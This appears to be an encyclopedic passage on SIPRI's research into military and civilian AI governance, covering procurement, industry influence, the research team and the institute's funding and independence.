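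Experts disagreed about how likely and serious these dangers are, but Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink concluded that systematic responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of them. One of their examples suggests this is too optimistic. The Chinese drone maker DJI has publicly opposed the use of its products as weapons, yet armies have used its drones on a massive scale in Ukraine. A developer can foresee and object to a harmful use but still have little control over it once customers own the product. Responsible innovation seems more promising for AI that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can monitor use and block accounts.

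The researchers did not think developers would solve the problem alone. They found that the largest AI companies routinely took measures against misuse, but did so inconsistently and varied in how much they disclosed about their methods. The smaller firms they consulted rarely treated harmful uses as a priority and felt less able to deal with them. A company that spends money on safety also risks falling behind competitors that don't, so the researchers called for governments to ensure minimum standards.

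The report advises companies to explain how they assess risks, make it safer for outsiders to test models, and share methods with smaller firms. It recommends that universities include the subject in technical courses and peer review. It also says that governments should support independent testing and give small companies practical help, while international organisations coordinate their work. Most of these measures would be useful even if the more speculative dangers never appeared. The report leaves governments to decide which standards to make compulsory and how to punish companies that ignore them.

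SIPRI has since turned to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It published an essay in 2025 on their implications for peace and security and held a public webinar about it. According to SIPRI, Boulanin discussed whether agents pose fundamentally new problems for international security at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

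### Procurement and industry

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, so governments can influence its design by refusing to pay for systems that don't meet their conditions. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) examines how governments could use this power.

Procurement starts when a military identifies something it needs. Officials then talk to suppliers, invite and compare proposals, test the product and decide whether to accept it. States can address their legal duties at each stage, but Goussac and Boulanin found that this happens only if states deliberately organise procurement that way. For example, a ministry buying software that proposes targets could require bidders to provide test results for different population groups, so that its lawyers can check for bias before anyone uses the software. If the ministry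 asks only after signing the contract, the supplier may refuse or charge extra.

Many governments are trying to buy AI faster, which makes such checks harder. SIPRI points out in an essay on the same subject that buying finished commercial products saves time but gives the military less control over design and testing, so it may end up with a system that is unsafe or does not meet its needs. Officials therefore need to know enough to recognise misleading sales claims.

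Goussac and Boulanin recommended that states adapt procurement to their legal and political commitments, publish what they expect from suppliers, and discuss the subject internationally. SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented the findings in Geneva in March 2026, at a side event during the CCW expert group's session on autonomous weapons. A single government can begin to follow the recommendations without waiting for others, which is a practical advantage over a treaty. A small country may have less success, though, if a large supplier doesn't need its business.

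In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) supported considering IHL when engineers design a system, but warned that states might leave too much of the responsibility for following the law to industry. The law binds states in war, and a company cannot know in advance where a commander will use its product or which civilians will be nearby. In *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (October 2026), SIPRI answered three common questions about the law and private firms.

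In September 2026 the Governance of AI Programme held a closed two-day dialogue in Stockholm. Officials from defence and foreign ministries, company representatives, academics and experts from NATO, the Red Cross and a UN research institute compared how states and suppliers deal with each other during design and procurement, and how far they consider IHL. SIPRI (2026) said the dialogue was part of a wider project to advise states on turning legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry.

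#### The risk of undue influence

In November SIPRI published *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a report on the companies involved and their influence on policy. Blanchard and Bruun drew on it for a SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when businesses gain too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them, in this case the norms and standards that states are discussing for military AI.

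Companies already take part in those discussions. The REAIM summits have included them since 2023, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect their views. Many states welcome this because companies develop and maintain the technology and can explain what a rule would require in practice. States also insist that only they may make the final decisions. Blanchard and Bruun think this formal power is not enough. Diplomats who do not understand the technology may depend on a supplier to tell them which limits are feasible, and the supplier has a commercial interest in the answer. Governments therefore need to know enough to set the terms on which companies take part. They will need that knowledge at the UN dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where they are due to discuss what kind of outcome they want.

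The warning also applies to SIPRI's own methods. SIPRI expected the February 2025 bias workshop, which Palantir and OpenAI attended, to inform its later report. Palantir is also a subject of SIPRI's best-known research. It and the weapons company Anduril entered SIPRI's list of the world's 100 largest arms makers because of their 2025 sales, and grew faster than any other companies on it, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026).

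SIPRI said it held the 2025 workshop to bring technical and legal experts together on a question that had received too little study. Lawyers need to know how bias enters a system and whether developers can detect it, and companies have much of that knowledge. Excluding companies would reduce their influence on the research but also leave it less well informed. Government representatives and the Red Cross also took part, so the researchers did not hear only from companies.

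Companies could influence policy through SIPRI even though it does not make rules, because diplomats read its reports and some may take its advice as independent of the industry. There is no public evidence that Palantir or OpenAI changed any of its conclusions, although the discussions were private. SIPRI named both companies in its notice of the 2025 workshop but referred only to "industry actors" in its notice of the September 2026 dialogue. Readers could check for industry influence if SIPRI published the names of the companies it consults and the points on which it relied on them.

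## Who does the work and who pays for it

Governments pay for most of SIPRI's research. Companies attend some of its workshops but pay for very little of the research. Several of the foreign ministries that fund the institute also send diplomats to the talks on autonomous weapons. Whether this overlap affects SIPRI's work on AI depends partly on who does that work and how the money reaches them.

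### The team

The programme grew around Vincent Boulanin, who joined SIPRI in 2014, the year he completed a doctorate in political science in Paris. His dissertation was about the European arms industry's expansion into the wider security business, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Vincent Boulanin*. At SIPRI he first worked on both cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. His early co-authors, Maaike Verbruggen, Luke Richards and Kolja Brockmann, are not on the current team.

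In March 2026, SIPRI's web page for this research, *Artificial intelligence*, listed six people. Five belonged to the Governance of AI Programme, and the sixth, Lora Saalman, was an associate of the institute.

| Researcher | Position in 2026 | Main subjects | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Boulanin | Programme director | Autonomous weapons, military AI, misuse of civilian AI | Doctorate on the European arms industry |
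| Alexander Blanchard | Senior researcher | Control of autonomy in weapons, ethics, how organisations govern AI | Digital ethics fellow in London, assistant lecturer in Copenhagen |
| Netta Goussac | Senior researcher, later associate | Law on developing, buying and transferring weapons | Legal adviser to the Red Cross and the Australian government |
| Laura Bruun | Researcher, later senior researcher | How military AI affects compliance with IHL | Monitored civilian casualties for the group Airwars |
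| Jules Palayer | Researcher | Risks of civilian AI, regulation, responsible innovation | Junior lecturer in security studies at Leiden |
| Lora Saalman | Associate senior fellow | AI and nuclear risk | Senior fellow at the EastWest Institute |

Some of these researchers had already worked for, or close to, the organisations they now advise. Blanchard held a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute in London that was named after Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, according to SIPRI's *Dr Alexander Blanchard*. Goussac advised the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which later worked with SIPRI on limits to autonomy. Bruun, by contrast, assessed reports of civilians harmed by American and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq while at Airwars, according to Just Security's *Laura Bruun*. Such careers are normal in a small field and give the team practical knowledge,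 but people who have worked in the same few institutions may also share assumptions about which policies are realistic.

Judging by their published biographies, the team's researchers have backgrounds in political science, law and ethics rather than engineering. This suits a programme that writes mostly about rules, but it also means they need outsiders for technical judgements, such as whether a developer could detect a particular kind of bias. For SIPRI's (2025) report on civilian AI, they drew on more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations, and had help from an advisory board that included the roboticist Ludovic Righetti.

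Two positions seem to have changed during 2026. SIPRI's page still listed Goussac as a senior researcher in March, but by August the ICRC's page *Netta Goussac* listed her as special counsel at the firm Lexbridge and an associate senior researcher at SIPRI. By June the ICRC's page *Laura Bruun* listed Bruun as a senior researcher. In September, a staff list on the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's page *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* still gave her the lower title and omitted Goussac. Parts of that list are clearly old, so the ICRC's pages are probably more reliable. Boulanin presented the AI work at the Swedish Parliament in June, and Blanchard and Bruun published their essay on regulatory capture in late November, so all three were active at SIPRI in June or later.

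People outside the programme also contribute. Sibylle Bauer, SIPRI's director of studies for armament and disarmament, is responsible for all of the institute's work on emerging technologies. SIPRI lists Dustin A. Lewis, research director of a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, as another associate. He and Boulanin wrote a 2023 article on when armed forces can responsibly rely on AI.

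The team has about five researchers, which is few for the number of subjects it covers. If one of them left, the team could lose most of its expertise on a subject, as may have happened with procurement law when Goussac changed roles.

### The core grant

SIPRI receives two kinds of funding from the Swedish state. Parliament approves the core grant, which hardly changes. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs provides the strategic grant and decides it separately, and this grant has shrunk quickly.

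The figures below are in millions of Swedish kronor (SEK). The income and results figures come from the accounts in SIPRI's latest annual review and its *Annual Review 2024* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 112.9 | 104.5 | 112.6 |
| Core grant | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| External projects | 83.5 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
| Strategic grant (probably part of external projects) | 20.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
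| Core grant as share of income | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| Core and strategic grants as share of income | 43% | 42% | 38% |
| Result for the year | −4.6 | −6.0 | +1.8 |

The core grant was SEK 28,402,000 in each of these years, and SIPRI reported the same sum in its list of donors for 2020. An older, undated SIPRI list gives SEK 25,402,000, so Parliament raised the grant before 2020.

A grant that stays the same loses value as prices rise, and Swedish prices rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. The core grant would have covered 40 per cent of SIPRI's staff costs in 2023 (SEK 70.3 million) and 38 per cent in 2025 (SEK 75.4 million). SIPRI therefore has to win or renew other funding to pay most of its salaries.

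SIPRI used to depend less on outside money. An undated SIPRI text put the government's annual grant at about 45 per cent of the budget. The change was partly deliberate. In 2016 the Governing Board decided to broaden the institute's sources of funding to protect its finances and independence, according to SIPRI's *Policy on ethical Due Diligence on financial sponsorship*. Having many funders makes it easier for an institute to risk losing one, but it also increases the number of parties the institute may not want to displease.

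### The strategic grant

The strategic grant is hard to track because official sources use several names for it. *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2021-22*, a page on Openaid, the Swedish government's website for aid data, calls it "additional core support" and records SEK 31 million for 2021 and SEK 32.5 million for 2022. SIPRI lists SEK 20 million for 2023 as a "strategic grant". Openaid's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2024* records SEK 15 million for 2024 as a "core contribution", which is separate from Parliament's core grant. In 2025 the ministry announced SEK 14 million in additional funding. These payments are probably all the same grant, in which case it fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

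SIPRI's accounts don't list this money separately. It is almost certainly included under "funding from external projects", because the other lines are too small to hold it. In 2025, for example, royalties and other income together came to about SEK 1.2 million. If SIPRI booked the whole grant in 2025, the Swedish state supplied at least 38 per cent of its income that year, rather than the quarter identifiable from the accounts alone. The share may be somewhat higher, since other Swedish public bodies also pay for projects. In 2023 the foreign ministry gave another SEK 3 million for a climate security hub.

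The strategic grant also comes with more direction than the core grant. According to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025), the SEK 14 million would focus on disinformation during conflict, migration and forced displacement, and climate and security, with particular attention to regions that matter to Sweden. Military AI was not on the list, although work on disinformation could touch on AI.

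Ministers cannot set SIPRI's research topics, but extra money for chosen topics has a similar effect if the institute needs the money. This influence is mild and open. The ministry announced the 2025 grant in May, well into the year it was meant for, which must make it difficult to plan research or hire people.

### The loss of 2024 and the recovery

SIPRI lost SEK 4.6 million in 2023 and SEK 6.0 million in 2024. The 2024 loss followed a drop of nearly SEK 12 million in external project funding, while staff costs rose by more than SEK 5 million. In its accounts, SIPRI blamed the "global security situation" for its financial difficulties and called stable, long-term funding crucial to its independent research.

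In 2025 SIPRI made a surplus of SEK 1.8 million. External projects brought in SEK 7 million more than the year before, and administrative costs fell from SEK 10.9 million to SEK 6.0 million, while staff costs hardly changed.

SIPRI's finances improved a great deal in 2025, but its reported operating surplus of SEK 3.1 million overstates the improvement. The institute's income that year included SEK 4.1 million of "capitalized work", which no funder paid. This is an accounting entry for work that the institute did itself and recorded as an asset because it expects the work to be useful for years. Without such entries, SIPRI would have had an operating loss of about SEK 1.1 million in 2025, compared with about SEK 10.8 million in 2024. It has still earned back less than a fifth of what it lost in 2023 and 2024.

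### Who paid for the AI work

SIPRI publishes how much each donor gave to the whole institute, but usually not what the money was for, so nobody can work out the AI programme's budget from its donor lists. Descriptions of individual projects are better evidence, and they identify the funder of two large projects.

SIPRI's donor lists contain little information about individual projects. For example, the Carnegie Corporation gave a grant for the project on AI and nuclear risk, but it does not appear in the list for 2020, the year of the project's final report. SIPRI may have recorded the grant in an earlier year.

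The EU paid for the work on responsible innovation in civilian AI, a joint project with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), under Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269. Member state governments run the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP) jointly through the Council, so the money came from the EU's foreign policy side rather than from a research agency that judges competing scientific proposals. The ICRC's *Alexander Blanchard* also names the Council as the funder.

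How the EU's money reached SIPRI is harder to trace. SIPRI reported SEK 9.3 million from the EU and SEK 2.9 million from UNODA in its donor list for 2023, the year the project began. UNODA, as SIPRI's partner, may have passed on EU money. If so, its payment is the best indication of how much SIPRI received for the project that year. The EU figure is a poor guide because the EU was already paying SIPRI about EUR 1.8 million in 2020, before the project existed.

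SIPRI's donor lists only suggest who may have funded its first studies of autonomy. The 2016 list included the German, Dutch, Swiss and Finnish foreign ministries and the European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities. The Dutch ministry gave almost EUR 1.2 million that year. Any of these donors could have supported the mapping study, which was under way by early 2017, but the list does not connect them to it.

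Canada's defence department helped present SIPRI's procurement report in Geneva, and the ICRC was a partner in the 2020 study of limits on autonomy, but either could have taken part without paying for the research.

### Independence from the funders

A foreign ministry that pays for research on autonomous weapons may also be negotiating about them. It would like its own position described as reasonable, and the researchers would like another grant. These interests can affect the research even if nobody asks for a change in the text. The ministry can pay for a study of one question and not another, or a researcher can choose a softer word with the next grant application in mind.

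SIPRI's donors in 2023 included the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Norway, France, Japan and South Korea, and the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The Dutch ministry was the largest of these donors, giving SEK 6.0 million. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on military AI that year, but nothing in the donor list links the payment to the summit or to AI.

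Defence ministries gave much less in 2023. Australia's and Taiwan's together paid about SEK 640,000, well under 1 per cent of SIPRI's income. The amount varies from year to year. In 2020 the Swiss defence department gave CHF 1.5 million, the largest foreign contribution after the EU's.

#### Many funders, but one large one

The range of donors gives SIPRI some protection against donor influence. It named 35 donors for 2023, and their interests often conflict. In one earlier year, according to an undated SIPRI list, it received money from both the Chinese embassy and Taiwan's defence ministry, which would be hard to please with the same research on East Asian security.

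Industry is almost absent from SIPRI's funders. The 2023 list includes no AI company or large arms maker, though it includes about SEK 690,000 from Battelle, an American non-profit research contractor. An older SIPRI list includes Saab, the Swedish arms company, but for only SEK 3,505, far too little to pay for research. Any industry influence on the AI work is therefore more likely to come through the workshops than through funding.

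The Swedish foreign ministry accounted for 47 per cent of all the money listed for 2023, counting the core grant, which the list enters under the ministry's name. The EU came second with 8 per cent. SIPRI could probably survive the loss of any one foreign donor, but it could not easily replace the Swedish money. One part of that money, the strategic grant, has already shrunk quickly.

#### The rules on accepting money

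SIPRI states that it refuses money from anyone who tries to influence the results of its research. Under the 2016 policy, SIPRI should avoid a donor that tries to steer results, wants the institute to support an agenda it does not share, or expects too much endorsement in return. It should also turn down money that would drive its agenda and compromise its independence "even if that is not what the donor intends".

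That last rule is the most relevant to project funding and the hardest to apply. A donor can behave properly and still shift the institute's attention towards whatever it funds. The policy sets no threshold, such as a maximum share of a programme's budget from one source.

A committee of SIPRI's senior managers, chaired by the director, decides doubtful cases. It meets only when the management becomes aware of an ethical problem, and it shares its minutes with the board and staff. These arrangements are sensible, but everyone on the committee is also responsible for keeping the institute solvent, and the policy does not require SIPRI to tell the public which donors it has refused. SIPRI says that Swedish Fundraising Control, which monitors charities, provides an outside audit. Such an audit can establish whether a charity is well run, but it isn't designed to judge whether a report on autonomous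 weapons treated the case for a ban fairly.

#### Signs in the work itself

Some of SIPRI's publications disagree with governments that fund it. The French and British foreign ministries were donors in 2023, and two years later SIPRI's researchers criticised both countries' promise of human control over nuclear weapons as insufficient, though both governments had presented it as a safeguard. The criticism was polite, asking the nuclear-armed states to do more without accusing any of them of bad faith.

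The politeness may not come from the funding. Researchers who want diplomats to attend their workshops have reason to be tactful whoever pays, and many would probably favour practical, gradual measures anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell tact, conviction and caution about money apart, because all three lead to much the same text.

The AI programme is probably more dependent on individual funders than the institute as a whole. SIPRI has 35 donors, but one or two grants may pay most of the salaries of the AI team, which has about five people. The EU project was due to last three years from 2023, so the team has presumably had to look for other money since. The most likely sources are governments, most of which have their own position on military AI.
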